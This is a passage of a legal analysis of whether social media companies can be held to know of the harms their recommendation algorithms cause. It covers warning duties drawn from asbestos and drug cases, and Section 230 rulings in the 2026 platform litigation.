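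Treating algorithms like employees would also recreate the problem of divided knowledge. *A Change is Gonna Come* (Cyphert and Martin 2022) describes how Lara Putnam, a University of Pittsburgh professor, repeatedly reported Facebook groups that appeared to be seeking children for sexual purposes. Facebook mostly replied that the groups met its standards, and its recommendation system kept suggesting similar groups to her. Cyphert and Martin write that the reporting and recommendation systems did not appear to "speak to each other". If each system were an employee, a court would still have to decide whether to combine what the two had recorded.

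### California's attempt to settle the question by statute

California's legislature came close to making this question much simpler for some civil rights claims. Its 2025 bill, SB 771, provided that using an algorithm to relay content "may be considered to be an act of the platform", separate from the content's message. The bill, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 771*, also presumed that every platform has "actual knowledge" of how its algorithms work. According to the California Legislature's analysis, it covered social media platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue that violated certain civil rights laws or helped others do so. The penalty would have been up to $1 million for a knowing violation and up to $500,000 for a reckless one, and a court could have doubled it if the platform knew or should have known that the plaintiff was a minor.

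The argument for such a rule is that only the platform can examine its algorithm, so it should not benefit from saying it didn't understand the results. The free-speech group FIRE (2025) objected that the bill would treat a platform as knowing how its algorithms worked in every interaction with every user. It asked the governor to veto the bill, arguing that the bill violated the First Amendment and that Section 230 overrode it.

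The bill passed 51 to 2 in the Assembly and 30 to 8 in the final Senate vote. LegiScan's *CA SB771* records that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025, and that the veto was final by March 2026. The Blaze's *Gavin Newsom vetoes legislation* (2025) reports that he called the bill "premature". In his letter to the Senate, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), he wrote that if existing laws prove inadequate, "they should be bolstered at that time". So he left open whether the idea was sound, and his published reason was not that presuming knowledge was unfair.

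SB 771 would not have helped the teenager in the example, because showing somebody dieting videos doesn't violate the civil rights laws it listed. The bill also didn't make clear what a platform would be presumed to know, which any similar law would have to specify. A platform that knows how its algorithm operates does not necessarily know that a particular user is distressed, or that the videos are hurting her. If courts had read the bill as presuming only knowledge of how the algorithm operates, it would have achieved less than either side expected. If they had read it as presuming all three kinds of knowledge, almost no violations would have counted as "reckless", the category with lower penalties.

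### Dropping the question of knowledge

In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Martin Petrin (2026) thinks courts mostly don't need to decide whether a company knows what its algorithm does. He wants them to ask whether the enterprise as a whole met an objective standard of care, without first finding an individual at fault. He observes that courts in recent AI cases already tend to look at the organization's conduct, such as how it designed a system and managed the risks. One of his examples is a Canadian tribunal's decision to hold Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website's chatbot gave.

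The main advantage of this approach is that a plaintiff doesn't have to prove what anybody was thinking. Petrin also expects true gaps in liability to be rare, because an injury can usually be traced to a company's failure in design, testing, warning or supervision. He identifies two exceptions, which are cases where the harm was unforeseeable even though everybody took reasonable care, and cases where the law requires specific intent or knowledge that no person or company had.

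The second exception covers many of the claims companies fear most. An objective standard cannot establish fraud and usually cannot justify punitive damages. Petrin finds some support in American decisions on "collective scienter", which he reads as allowing courts to combine several employees' states of mind. That support is thin because one of the two decisions he cites came from a federal trial court in Florida in 2000, and the appeals court above it is now among those that broadly require a guilty individual.

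A court applying an objective standard also has to decide how much care to require. If no large platform tests its recommender for effects on distressed teenagers, a company will argue that it followed industry practice. American courts can find a whole industry careless, but they need evidence that the test was practical. In the dieting example, the company's own researchers supplied that evidence by finding the pattern.

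### When a company can question its own files

Companies increasingly let employees search internal documents with AI assistants, which makes it harder to excuse not having found a report. Elija Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes measuring what a company knows by how quickly and reliably its systems can establish a fact. For each way of finding it:

score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + search time ÷ reference time)

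The company's score is the score of its best method, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score passes a threshold that depends on the legal standard. The error rate combines the chances that the search misses the document, that the AI misdescribes it, and that the check on the answer fails.

If those chances are 10%, 5% and 5%, the whole process works about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95). With a reference time of one hour, a company whose assistant finds the dieting report in ten seconds scores 0.81. A company whose only method is a month in the archives, or 160 working hours, would score about 0.006 even with a perfect search. With a threshold of 0.75, the first company would count as knowing about the pattern and the second wouldn't, although they hold the same report.

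Perrier is right that the effort a search takes should matter. He suggests that skipping an easy search may be evidence of wilful blindness, which is plausible if an engineer suspected a problem and decided not to check. But the score measures how easily a company could answer a question once someone thinks to ask it. An engineer with no reason to connect watch time with dieting would not run the search. The formula is therefore much better suited to showing that a company should have known than that it actually knew. A judge would also have to choose the threshold and the reference time, and those choices could decide the case.

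The same tools could change how courts treat raw data. In the Dynex case, investors lost partly because they could not identify any report the company had compiled from its figures on loan defaults. Requiring one was reasonable when a report took analysts weeks. If an AI agent could produce it from the company's logs in an afternoon, the lack of a report is a weaker excuse, at least for a company that had some reason to look.

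### What the teenager's lawyer would have to prove

| Approach | Did the company know about the dieting pattern? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer's mind (Quoine) | Not through its ranking engineers. Yes from the date of the report, if the researchers' knowledge counts | The report, its date and recipients, and who was able to change the recommender |
| The company's systems (Bant) | Probably, once the report existed and the recommender kept running unchanged | How the company scored and audited its recommendations, how often the pattern recurred, and what it did after the report |
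| The algorithm's conduct (Diamantis) | A court could infer it from the pattern of injuries | Logs showing the pattern, many similar injuries, and the company's control over the recommender and profit from it |
| An objective standard (Petrin) | It makes no difference | That a careful company would have tested for this or acted on the report, and that doing so would have prevented the injury |

The internal report matters most in the first two rows. Without it, a court following Quoine would find that nobody knew. A court following Bant would have to rely on the company's failure to check, so the plaintiff would need to show that the risk was obvious or that warning signs, such as complaints from parents, had accumulated. The outcome under Diamantis's approach would change least, but the approach would be at its least convincing because it would treat the company as knowing something that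 no one there had ever noticed.

Once a company has an internal report of the harm, Bant's approach seems the most useful for claims that require recklessness, because the court examines what the company did after it had notice. Three days of inaction would be very weak evidence of recklessness, but a year in which the company read the logs every week to improve watch time would be strong evidence. An American court could reach much the same result by following the D.C. Circuit's reasoning in the SAIC case, without adopting Bant's theory. For an ordinary injury claim, Petrin's standard is simpler and should be enough.

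Fraud would remain difficult under all of these approaches, because knowing about the pattern doesn't make anything the company told the public false.

The lawyer would also need technical proof that the pattern was real. The recommender has no label for "distressed", only a viewing history, so an expert would have to show that the histories that triggered dieting videos belonged mostly to unhappy teenagers. The expert could then remove the sad videos from those histories, run the model again and see whether the dieting videos dropped in the ranking. This test requires the version of the model that was running when the teenager used the app, and a company that retrains its recommender every few days may no longer have it.

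## When must a company warn about a harm its own research found?

Suppose the video company in the dieting example reads its researchers' report, believes it and tells nobody. A teenager who became ill could sue for failure to warn. In California, she would have to show that the company knew, or had reason to know, that its product was dangerous, that it had no reason to think users would recognize the danger, and that it failed to take reasonable care to warn them adequately (Justice Groban, 2026, *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*). She would also have to show that a warning would have prevented her injury.

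The internal report is strong evidence of what the company knew. A user can't tell from her own feed that the system has learned to follow sad videos with dieting ones, even if, as the company will argue, everybody has heard that social media can be bad for teenagers. The hardest thing for her to prove is usually what she or her parents would have done if the company had warned them.

### What a manufacturer has to find out

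Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation from 1936 until 1969, when asbestosis, a lung disease, disabled him. He knew the dust was bad for him, but the workers told one another that it "dissolves as it hits your lungs". He sued eleven manufacturers of asbestos insulation and died before the trial. During his career, none of the manufacturers warned insulation workers of the danger or tested how their products affected the people using them.

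Judge Wisdom (1973), in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation*, upheld the jury's verdict against six companies and held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. Manufacturers must keep up with the science, and courts presume they know its findings. They must also test their products, and the greater the danger, the more research they must do. Under this rule, a platform could not defend itself just by saying it had never studied teenagers.

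One study in evidence was falsely reassuring. In 1945, researchers examined insulation workers in Navy shipyards, found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work "relatively safe". But 95% of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes longer to show. Twenty years later, another team examined 1,522 insulation workers and found signs of asbestosis in almost half. A two-week launch test could likewise miss a harm that builds up over a school year.

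Judge Wisdom accepted that asbestos insulation might be useful enough to justify selling it. But he said workers still had a right to decide for themselves whether to take the risk, which they couldn't do without a warning.

### Negligence and strict liability

Carl Anderson, an electrician who had worked around asbestos at a California naval shipyard, sued the manufacturers under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. He argued that it shouldn't matter whether they could have known of the danger. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), Justice Panelli disagreed, since nobody can warn of something unknowable. A manufacturer is strictly liable for failing to warn only if the risk was "known or knowable" when it made or distributed the product.

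The two versions of the claim still differ. In negligence, the jury asks whether a reasonably careful manufacturer would have known about the risk and warned of it. The manufacturer's reasons for not warning don't matter in strict liability if the best generally recognized science of the time would have revealed the risk. Panelli gives the example of a manufacturer whose own tests contradict the outside research. Its decision not to warn might be reasonable, and therefore not negligent, but it could still be strictly liable. Justice Mosk, who dissented in part, thought the distinction often made little practical difference because the plaintiff has to prove actual or constructive knowledge either way.

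Social media companies are often in the opposite position from the manufacturer in Panelli's example, because their own studies found harm while outside scientists still disagree. A company sued under strict liability will argue that the science is unsettled. The plaintiff can answer that the company itself knew, but it is unclear how much weight an unpublished study carries under a test based on generally recognized science. Negligence is probably the safer claim, since a careful company would take its own data seriously even if nobody else had seen them.

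### A product that changes every week

Many states also require a seller to warn customers after the sale if it learns of a serious risk and can reach them at reasonable cost. This duty is particularly clear for drug companies. According to Groban, makers of brand-name drugs must keep their labels up to date on side effects that they know about or that science could reveal.

An app has no single date of sale, because the company keeps releasing new versions and chooses new videos whenever somebody opens the app. A court could therefore reasonably treat everything the company supplies after a finding as supplied with knowledge of it. The plaintiff might then not need the special rule for warnings after sale. Even if she did, a company that can notify every user would have difficulty arguing that it could not reach them.

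Frequent updates make it harder to write an accurate warning. If the company retrains its recommender and the dieting pattern disappears, a warning about that pattern is out of date. The company could use vaguer wording that covers every version, but Panelli worried that manufacturers could escape liability with warnings so broad that they are practically useless.

Warning only the users who seem to be at risk is a partial solution. Suppose 2% of a million teenage users are in serious danger, and a model flags 80% of them along with 5% of everyone else. The company would warn 16,000 teenagers who need it and 49,000 who don't, and it would miss 4,000. Those errors are tolerable for a warning, though they would be hard to defend if the company were closing accounts. The bigger problem is privacy, since a message telling parents that an algorithm has flagged their child as vulnerable is much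 more intrusive than a warning label.

### How certain must a finding be?

Courts have not set a minimum probability of harm above which a company must warn. Judge Wisdom's test was whether a reasonable person would want to know about the risk before deciding whether to take it. He relied on an earlier case in which the court required a warning for a polio vaccine that gave polio to about one person in a million, because the possible injury was so serious.

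That case shows that a very small risk can require a warning, but the size of the risk was not in doubt. Internal research tends to leave the size of the risk uncertain. Project Mercury, for example, ended after a one-week pilot that Meta considered flawed.

The Gilead litigation centered on a small internal study of this kind. Gilead Sciences sold an HIV drug called TDF, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2001. It also ran a two-week trial in which 20 people took a related drug, TAF, and 10 took TDF. Patients who later sued say Gilead already knew from laboratory research that TAF worked as well at a much lower dose and posed less risk to kidneys, bones and teeth, and that the trial confirmed this. They allege that Gilead shelved TAF in 2004 to protect its sales of TDF, then brought it out in 2015, two years before the TDF patent expired. Gilead replies that the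 trial showed no meaningful improvement. The company says it would otherwise have gone ahead with TAF, because it expected a better drug to attract new patients and bring in an extra $1 billion.

Patients who took Gilead's drug TDF conceded that it was not defective, but argued that Gilead had negligently delayed a newer drug it knew was safer. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2024), the California Court of Appeal let that claim proceed, holding that a manufacturer's duty of care can go beyond avoiding defects. But the court also held that Gilead had no duty to tell TDF users about the newer drug while that drug was still in development.

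On August 3, 2026, the California Supreme Court reversed the decision on negligence and ordered judgment for Gilead. Groban, writing for five of the seven justices, reasoned that a company cannot know that one drug is safer than another before large clinical trials. Fewer than one in eight drugs that enter human trials win approval. He also feared that companies would neglect new treatments to improve old ones, or stop running early studies that patients could later use against them. In a dissent quoted in At the Lectern's *Supreme Court finds no liability for delay in marketing alternative* (2026), Justice Evans called the result "sweeping immunity" for companies that intentionally delay safer drugs.

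Social media companies will probably cite this ruling, but it may not help them much. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* points out that the court left open what happens when the alternative has already succeeded in large trials, and what duties manufacturers outside the drug industry have. (The firm represented industry groups that supported Gilead, so it had little reason to exaggerate the gaps.) Instagram had already tested hidden like counts on its users and could launch them without a regulator's permission. Unlike the Gilead patients, the plaintiffs suing the platforms also allege that the products are defective.

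Groban's doubts about small studies would help a company more if its only evidence were a short pilot. Even then, a company needs much less certainty to issue a warning than to launch a drug, and it can tell users that the evidence is preliminary. A warning also costs very little, whereas Gilead expected to spend about $100 million to finish testing TAF and bring it to market. Groban himself called keeping labels accurate "fundamentally different" from paying to develop another product. These cases suggest that a company with a doubtful finding should at least do more research, and should warn users in the meantime if the possible injury is grave.

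### Should the company have warned the school?

Breathitt County School District, in rural Kentucky, sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube over the cost of dealing with students' compulsive use of their platforms. The companies argued that they had no duty to warn a school district, because it doesn't use the product in the way that harms students. Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who is handling the federal social media litigation in Oakland, rejected that argument in her *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Under Kentucky law, a company has to warn if it knew or should have known that its product created a foreseeable risk to the plaintiff, and a jury usually decides whether that was the case.

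The district had evidence that the companies were thinking about schools. In 2015 a Meta employee wrote that the company needed to optimize for "sneaking a look at your phone under your desk" during chemistry. Meta also planned its growth "high-school-by-high-school". A YouTube document described investing in schools as a way to win children's loyalty early, "potentially for life". The judge concluded that a jury could find that harm to school districts was foreseeable.

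The companies also argued that the district could not base its claim on their failure to warn students. Gonzalez Rogers saw no meaningful distinction between the groups, because the companies had not warned anyone who might foreseeably be harmed, whether students, parents or schools. That settled the motion, but the distinction would matter if a company had warned only one group. A 13-year-old who can't stop scrolling may ignore a warning that would lead a parent to take the phone away at night.

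### Would anyone have listened?

Kentucky courts presume that people would have followed a warning and acted to reduce the risk, but a company can try to prove otherwise. The companies said this presumption applied only to physical injuries, such as allergic reactions, but cited no authority for that limit. They also objected that the district had not shown what the warning should have said. Gonzalez Rogers replied that a jury only has to decide whether the companies should have given a warning, and that a court could work out the wording later.

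The companies' best evidence was that the district kept using social media to communicate with parents and students after it sued. The judge did not find this conclusive. The district could have kept its own accounts and still adopted stricter phone rules years earlier. For the 2023–24 school year, for example, its high school bought containers to store students' phones during class.

A jury might have been harder to persuade, because the companies could argue that the district already knew enough. It had blocked social media on its network in 2016, and its superintendent testified that from 2017 he spent about a fifth of his time on social media problems. But the blocking also suggests that the district acted on the dangers it understood. Gonzalez Rogers made a similar distinction when she ruled that the district had sued in time, because dealing with what students posted did not mean that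 the superintendent knew how the apps' design affected them.

A company can also dispute whether a warning would have changed an individual user's behavior. Borel testified that if he had known how dangerous asbestos was, "I would have gotten out of it". Yet in 1964 a doctor told him that his work might be causing the cloudy areas on his lung X-rays and advised him to avoid the dust as much as he could. He stayed in the trade for five more years. A defense lawyer would use that against him, although advice to avoid dust is much weaker than a warning that it can kill.

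Fortune (2026) reports that the companies settled in May 2026, a few weeks before a trial meant as a test for about 1,200 similar cases, so no jury decided whether a warning would have helped Breathitt. The companies paid roughly $27 million in total, including $9 million from Meta, according to records described in the Miami Herald's *Social media companies pay $27 million to settle Kentucky school district's lawsuit*.

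### Section 230 and the company's own knowledge

The platforms also say that Section 230 protects them, and Meta (2025) argued in an appeal brief that it was immune from the failure-to-warn claims. Gonzalez Rogers allowed warning claims only where the duty comes from a company's independent knowledge of a foreseeable risk. A platform doesn't have to warn users of a "general possibility of harm". She contrasted two earlier cases. The plaintiff suing Internet Brands alleged that the company knew its website had created a specific danger, while the plaintiff suing the dating app Grindr made no such allegation.

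She found that Breathitt had evidence of this kind of knowledge about specific features. In a case like this, Section 230 may therefore block the warning claim altogether unless the plaintiff has internal research or other proof of what the company knew.

Higher courts could still disagree with her. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's and TikTok's appeals in August because Section 230 is a defense to liability, not a right to avoid being sued. The court did not decide whether Section 230 covers the warning claims, so the companies must wait for a final judgment to raise the point again.

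### The optimizer after the warning

If the company running Policy A adds a warning, its ranking system still maximizes minutes. Policy A harms 8% of users, and Policy B harms 5%. For the warning to protect as many people as switching to Policy B, three in eight of the users whom A would otherwise harm would have to read it, act on it and so avoid injury. Few users change their behavior when the company leaves it up to them. When Instagram made hiding like counts optional, hardly anyone hid them, though more people might have if the setting had mentioned a risk to their health.

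The company's usual testing could also weaken the warning. If engineers try several versions and keep the one that reduces users' time on the product the least, they will tend to choose the one that users ignore.

The law requires more than a warning when a reasonable safer design exists. Under California's risk-benefit test, a jury weighs the likelihood and severity of the danger against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of the alternative. Judge Wisdom treated asbestos insulation as a product nobody could make safe for its ordinary use, so a warning was the most its makers could offer. It is difficult to say a warning is the most a company can offer for its feed if it has already tested a less harmful version.

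A warning is also poorly suited to compulsive use, because it works by giving people a choice, and in Meta's Project Myst 28% of teenagers said they had trouble controlling their use of Instagram. Panelli quoted a statement from an older California decision that strict liability exists for people who are "powerless to protect themselves". A teenager who has tried to stop and failed fits that description better than most buyers of a faulty machine do.

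The best argument for warnings is that they also reach people who don't use the product. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Gupta Wessler argue that if Meta had told the public what it knew, parents would have limited their children's use, Congress might have passed new rules and the company would have lost advertising revenue. That pressure might persuade a company to change what its system maximizes, but it could still refuse. A design claim would address the system directly, but Gonzalez Rogers has barred the one over algorithms that promote addictive engagement. A school district may therefore be able to sue a company for failing to warn about its ranking system, but not for how the system works.

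## Can the algorithm itself be a defect, or only the silence about it?

Congress passed Section 230 in response to two libel cases, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court recounts in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). In 1991 a federal court found the online service CompuServe not liable for a defamatory newsletter, because it exercised little control over what it carried and didn't know about the statements. In 1995 a New York court held a competitor, Prodigy, liable for a user's post because it had acted as an editor by removing some other offensive messages. Congress feared that online services would either stop moderating or severely restrict what people could post, so it provided that no service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information somebody else provided.

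Unlike CompuServe or Prodigy, a ranking system picks posts for each user. Courts disagree about whether that still counts as publishing other people's information.

Companies also rely on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to punish speech, including through damages. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. It wrote that platforms make "expressive choices" when they use their own standards to decide what a feed shows. This defense sits uneasily with Section 230, because a company that uses both argues that the posts belong to other people but that the selection is its own speech. Plaintiffs have the opposite problem, since they want courts to treat the feed as the company's own speech under Section 230 but as mere conduct under the First Amendment.

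### What the school districts may sue over

In the federal social media litigation, Judge Gonzalez Rogers considered each alleged defect separately. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California restated the results in its February 2026 Breathitt order.

| Allowed design claims | Barred design claims |
|---|---|
| Weak age checks | No default limits on the length and frequency of sessions |
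| Ineffective parental controls | No blocks at certain times, such as school hours or late at night |
| Ineffective notifications to parents | A feed with no beginning or end |
| No time limits that users can opt into | Algorithms that promote addictive engagement |
| Accounts that are harder to delete than to create | Notifications of other people's posts, timed and grouped to promote addiction |
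| No labels on edited images | Short, disappearing or private content |
| Filters that change a user's appearance | Recommending minors' accounts to adult strangers |
| Poor tools for reporting child sexual abuse material | Publishing minors' locations |

The judge let the districts sue over the harm of compulsive use, apart from what users posted and from the companies' protected publishing and speech. A company can generally fix the defects that the districts may sue over without changing which posts it shows or when. A teenager chooses to switch on an optional time limit, whereas with a default limit the company itself stops showing posts. In the earlier example, a district could sue the company for refusing to offer an optional time limit, but not for refusing to re-rank its feed from Policy A to Policy B, even if the company had tested B.

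This line is coherent, but it leaves plaintiffs with the weaker remedies. According to evidence in the order, Meta projected that more than 99% of teenagers on Instagram would not use its optional time limit. Only 0.38% of young people's Instagram accounts had parental controls turned on. The districts cite these figures to show that Meta designed the tools badly. A defense lawyer could reply that if almost nobody uses optional limits, failing to offer them did little harm.

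The ranking system may still affect what a company pays. Breathitt estimated that its staff had lost $2.2 million to $3 million worth of time to social media, without dividing that sum between the features it could sue over and the barred ones. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that it did not have to. Under Kentucky law, the defects it could sue over need only be a substantial cause of the harm, so a jury could award damages for compulsive use that the protected algorithm also helped to cause. Gonzalez Rogers said she would handle evidence about barred features at trial, where a judge can exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value.

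### Why silence gets less protection

A company can warn users without removing, reordering or reading any posts. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, courts look at what a legal duty would require the company to do, and Section 230 blocks a duty to monitor other people's content. A judge can therefore hold that Section 230 protects the algorithm and still let a jury decide whether the company should have told people about it. In an earlier order, Gonzalez Rogers declined to bar claims over known addiction risks from "any platform features", which includes features the districts can't challenge directly.

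The main precedent is *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), in which a woman sued a website for failing to warn her about a rape scheme. The company had learned of the scheme from an outside source, and she did not allege that the site had carried any harmful messages between her and the rapists. The Ninth Circuit let her case proceed.

Meta can argue that its case is different because its knowledge comes from studying its own feed, and the alleged harm reaches users through that feed. The districts can answer that the company itself produced the information in its surveys and experiments. The districts have the better argument under the wording of the statute, but it is weaker when a finding concerns particular kinds of posts. A warning that "our feed shows dieting videos to unhappy teenagers" is close to a warning about other people's content.

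Gonzalez Rogers, too, had expressed "skepticism" about the "novel" warning theories and had let them proceed "for now", as the Ninth Circuit noted.

### Three judges who disagreed with their own precedent

Two Rohingya women sued Meta for at least $150 billion over attacks on their villages in Myanmar. They alleged that Facebook's 2009 algorithm promoted hateful posts because people reacted to them, and that the likes and comments encouraged users to write more. In the Ninth Circuit's April 2026 decision in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, Judge Ryan Nelson illustrated the theory with a user who posts a fish curry recipe and a conspiracy theory about the Rohingya. The conspiracy theory gets more reactions, so the algorithm shows it to more people, and the user posts fewer recipes.

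The women still lost because, under the circuit's precedents, matching users with posts is publishing, even if the users never asked for the posts. The court also found that the algorithm had not contributed to what made the posts unlawful, since the women did not plausibly allege that it treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from any others. The judges distinguished an earlier case about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive too fast, because that filter was dangerous whether or not anyone posted the result.

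All three judges then wrote or joined opinions arguing that these precedents go too far. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would protect decisions to publish, withdraw or alter a post, but not recommendations, which she compared to matchmaking. Nelson agreed that the court had gone too far but wanted to wait for a case about a modern, personalized algorithm, although Berzon thought this complaint did allege personalization. He also doubted that Facebook is a "product", since product liability traditionally covers physical goods. If other judges agree with him, plaintiffs could overcome a Section 230 defense and still lose their product claims, though a negligence claim might survive.

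Nelson would also restore the distinction between publishers and distributors, such as libraries and bookshops. Distributors were liable if they knew or had reason to know they were carrying defamatory material. A company's knowledge would then matter again, but internal research would not always provide the knowledge required. A finding that 8% of users are harmed doesn't identify an unlawful post, and most dieting videos are lawful.

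### If the feed is the company's own speech

The Third Circuit has already done what Berzon recommends. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), TikTok recommended "Blackout Challenge" videos, which encouraged viewers to choke themselves, to a ten-year-old girl. She died attempting the challenge, and her mother sued. The court reasoned that if a curated feed is the platform's own expression under *Moody*, then it is not content provided by someone else, and Section 230 does not apply.

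The reasoning would reach too many other cases, though the result is appealing on those facts. Letters to a newspaper are still the readers' words even though an editor chooses which ones to print. Congress also wrote Section 230 partly to protect services like Prodigy that exercised editorial judgment, so it would be strange if a company lost its protection by exercising it. Berzon's partial answer is that a recommendation carries a message of its own. Pushing a video to a child also differs greatly from deleting an obscene comment. Nelson, who leans toward the Third Circuit's view, conceded that whether a feed is speech under the First Amendment is a separate question from whose content it is under Section 230.

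A plaintiff who persuades a court that the algorithm is speech also gives the company a First Amendment argument. That argument doesn't end the case, because people can sometimes be liable for what they say. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also pointed out in *Moody* that the Court had not decided whether an algorithm that only maximizes engagement expresses anything.

Her reservation could matter a lot for the systems in this dispute. When λ is zero, the ranking score reflects only how long people are likely to watch, which is hard to call an editorial opinion. A company that adds a penalty for harm has a better claim to be expressing a view about what people should see, so its First Amendment defense would be stronger than that of a company that ignored its research. But its Section 230 defense might be weaker, because Nelson suggested that a ranking is more clearly the platform's own content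 when it is based on the platform's own values.

### Does the harm depend on the posts?

Massachusetts sued Meta over four sets of Instagram features: frequent notifications, with about 40 types on by default; endless scrolling and autoplay; posts that soon disappear; and unpredictable rewards. The state alleges, for example, that Meta deliberately delays new posts when a user refreshes the feed, to build suspense as a slot machine does. On April 10, 2026, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that Section 230 did not bar the case.

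The court read "publisher" as libel law does. On that reading, a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it concerns spreading information and blames the company for what the information contains. Massachusetts blamed the features, whatever the posts contained, so its claim did not meet the second condition. Several of these features, including the endless feed and disappearing posts, are on Gonzalez Rogers's barred list. The Massachusetts judges rejected her reasoning in a footnote, saying she did not appear to have considered the history of publisher liability or of the statute.

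But the Massachusetts test would not help every plaintiff. The court cited with approval *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), in which the Fourth Circuit barred a claim that Facebook steered racist content to receptive users for profit. That plaintiff could not show the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favored one type of content. The teenager who received dieting videos would probably lose for the same reason, although she might win in the Third Circuit. A teenager who couldn't stop scrolling at night would have a better case in Massachusetts, because her claim would not depend on what the feed showed her.

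The test also affects which internal research helps a plaintiff. Meta's studies of problematic use, including Project Myst, can support a claim about features. Its findings on body image and unwanted sexual advances mostly concern what other people posted or sent. Those findings could still support a claim that Meta misled the public, because Section 230 doesn't cover a company's own false statements. Massachusetts made such a claim but said it was not suing for failure to warn, so its highest court did not decide whether Section 230 protects a company that fails to warn.

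Judge Carolyn Kuhl takes a similar view in the California state litigation. After a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent, Meta argued that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Kuhl refused a new trial on June 9, 2026. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content". She also noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. Her approach requires that instruction, but it is probably hard to follow after weeks of evidence about a girl's use of Instagram.

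### Content claims under another name?

Critics think this distinction is artificial. They argue that nobody would scroll through an endless feed of blank posts, so the posts must be what keeps people there. Eric Goldman, a law professor who has long defended Section 230, writes in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* that the Massachusetts decision "severely limits, or perhaps eliminates" the statute there. Critics fear that lawyers can now rewrite a complaint about a post as a complaint about the feature that displayed it. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market group, argued on First Amendment grounds that "publication is not a public nuisance" in a brief quoted by Legal Newsline.

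The Massachusetts judges replied that a feature can need some content to work even if that content doesn't cause the harm. In *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Recognizes Section 230 Is No Bar* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which filed a brief supporting the state, welcomed the ruling as a step toward holding companies accountable when they knowingly or recklessly harm users for profit.

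For some features, an experiment could settle the factual part of this argument. Suppose a company turns off autoplay for a random group of users, offers them the same posts in the same order as other users, and finds that their late-night use falls by 15%. Autoplay must account for the difference, because both groups were offered the same posts. A plaintiff could ask whether the company has already run such a test.

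The critics have a stronger argument about ranking, because a company can't change the order of a feed without changing which posts people see. If a new ranking score reduces compulsive use, the reason may be that the company stopped trying to maximize viewing time, or that it stopped showing a certain kind of video. A plaintiff would need evidence that the harm comes from the total time and is much the same whatever people watch. Autoplay therefore seems a reasonable basis for a design claim under the Massachusetts test, while the ranking objective is a borderline case.

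### What the Ninth Circuit decided in August, and what it left open

On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's and TikTok's appeals as too early, without deciding whether Gonzalez Rogers had drawn the line in the right place. It also dismissed the plaintiffs' conditional cross-appeals, so no appellate court has reviewed her ruling protecting the algorithms either.

The decision depended on how the judges read a sentence in Section 230: "No cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state law. Meta argued that the first half must give companies a right not to face a lawsuit at all, which an appeal after trial could not restore. The judges thought Congress had probably included both halves just to be thorough, and noted that it grants immunity from suit explicitly when it wants to. The Massachusetts court had read the sentence the other way,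 so Meta got an early appeal there, but lost it.

Sophia Cope of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Deeplinks, 2026) that smaller services can't afford years of litigation and will remove lawful posts to avoid it. This is a serious drawback, though a service can still ask the trial judge to dismiss a weak case at the start.

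Several appeals could change the rules. The Rohingya plaintiffs asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear their case, and Meta opposed the request (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). A rehearing could overturn the precedents that treat recommendations as publishing, and Gonzalez Rogers would then have to follow the new rule. Google has said it will appeal the Los Angeles verdict, and Meta expects to have it overturned, but a California appeals court could not settle the question for the federal courts.

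Only the US Supreme Court can settle this question nationally. In August 2026 Meta asked it to review the Massachusetts decision (MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026)) and a Nevada ruling that let a similar state lawsuit proceed (MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026)). The Nevada petition raises the First Amendment as well as Section 230, so a ruling on it could settle more. The Massachusetts court did not decide the First Amendment question. A judge there is due to try the case without a jury in May 2027, according to Law360's *Meta Set For 2027 Trial In Mass. Social Media Addiction Case*. Since Massachusetts is not suing over a failure to warn, its case is also poorly suited to deciding whether a company can be liable for keeping quiet about its algorithm. The Ninth Circuit will probably face that question first, after a final judgment in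 the federal litigation.

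## What did proof of knowledge cost companies at trial?

Two juries that heard evidence from Meta's internal files returned verdicts in March 2026. On March 24, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had acted willfully and ordered it to pay the state of New Mexico $375 million. On March 25, a jury in Los Angeles ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a young woman known in court papers as K.G.M. In the Los Angeles case, a company could lose on the main question about knowledge even if it had not known of the harm.

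### What the Los Angeles jury decided

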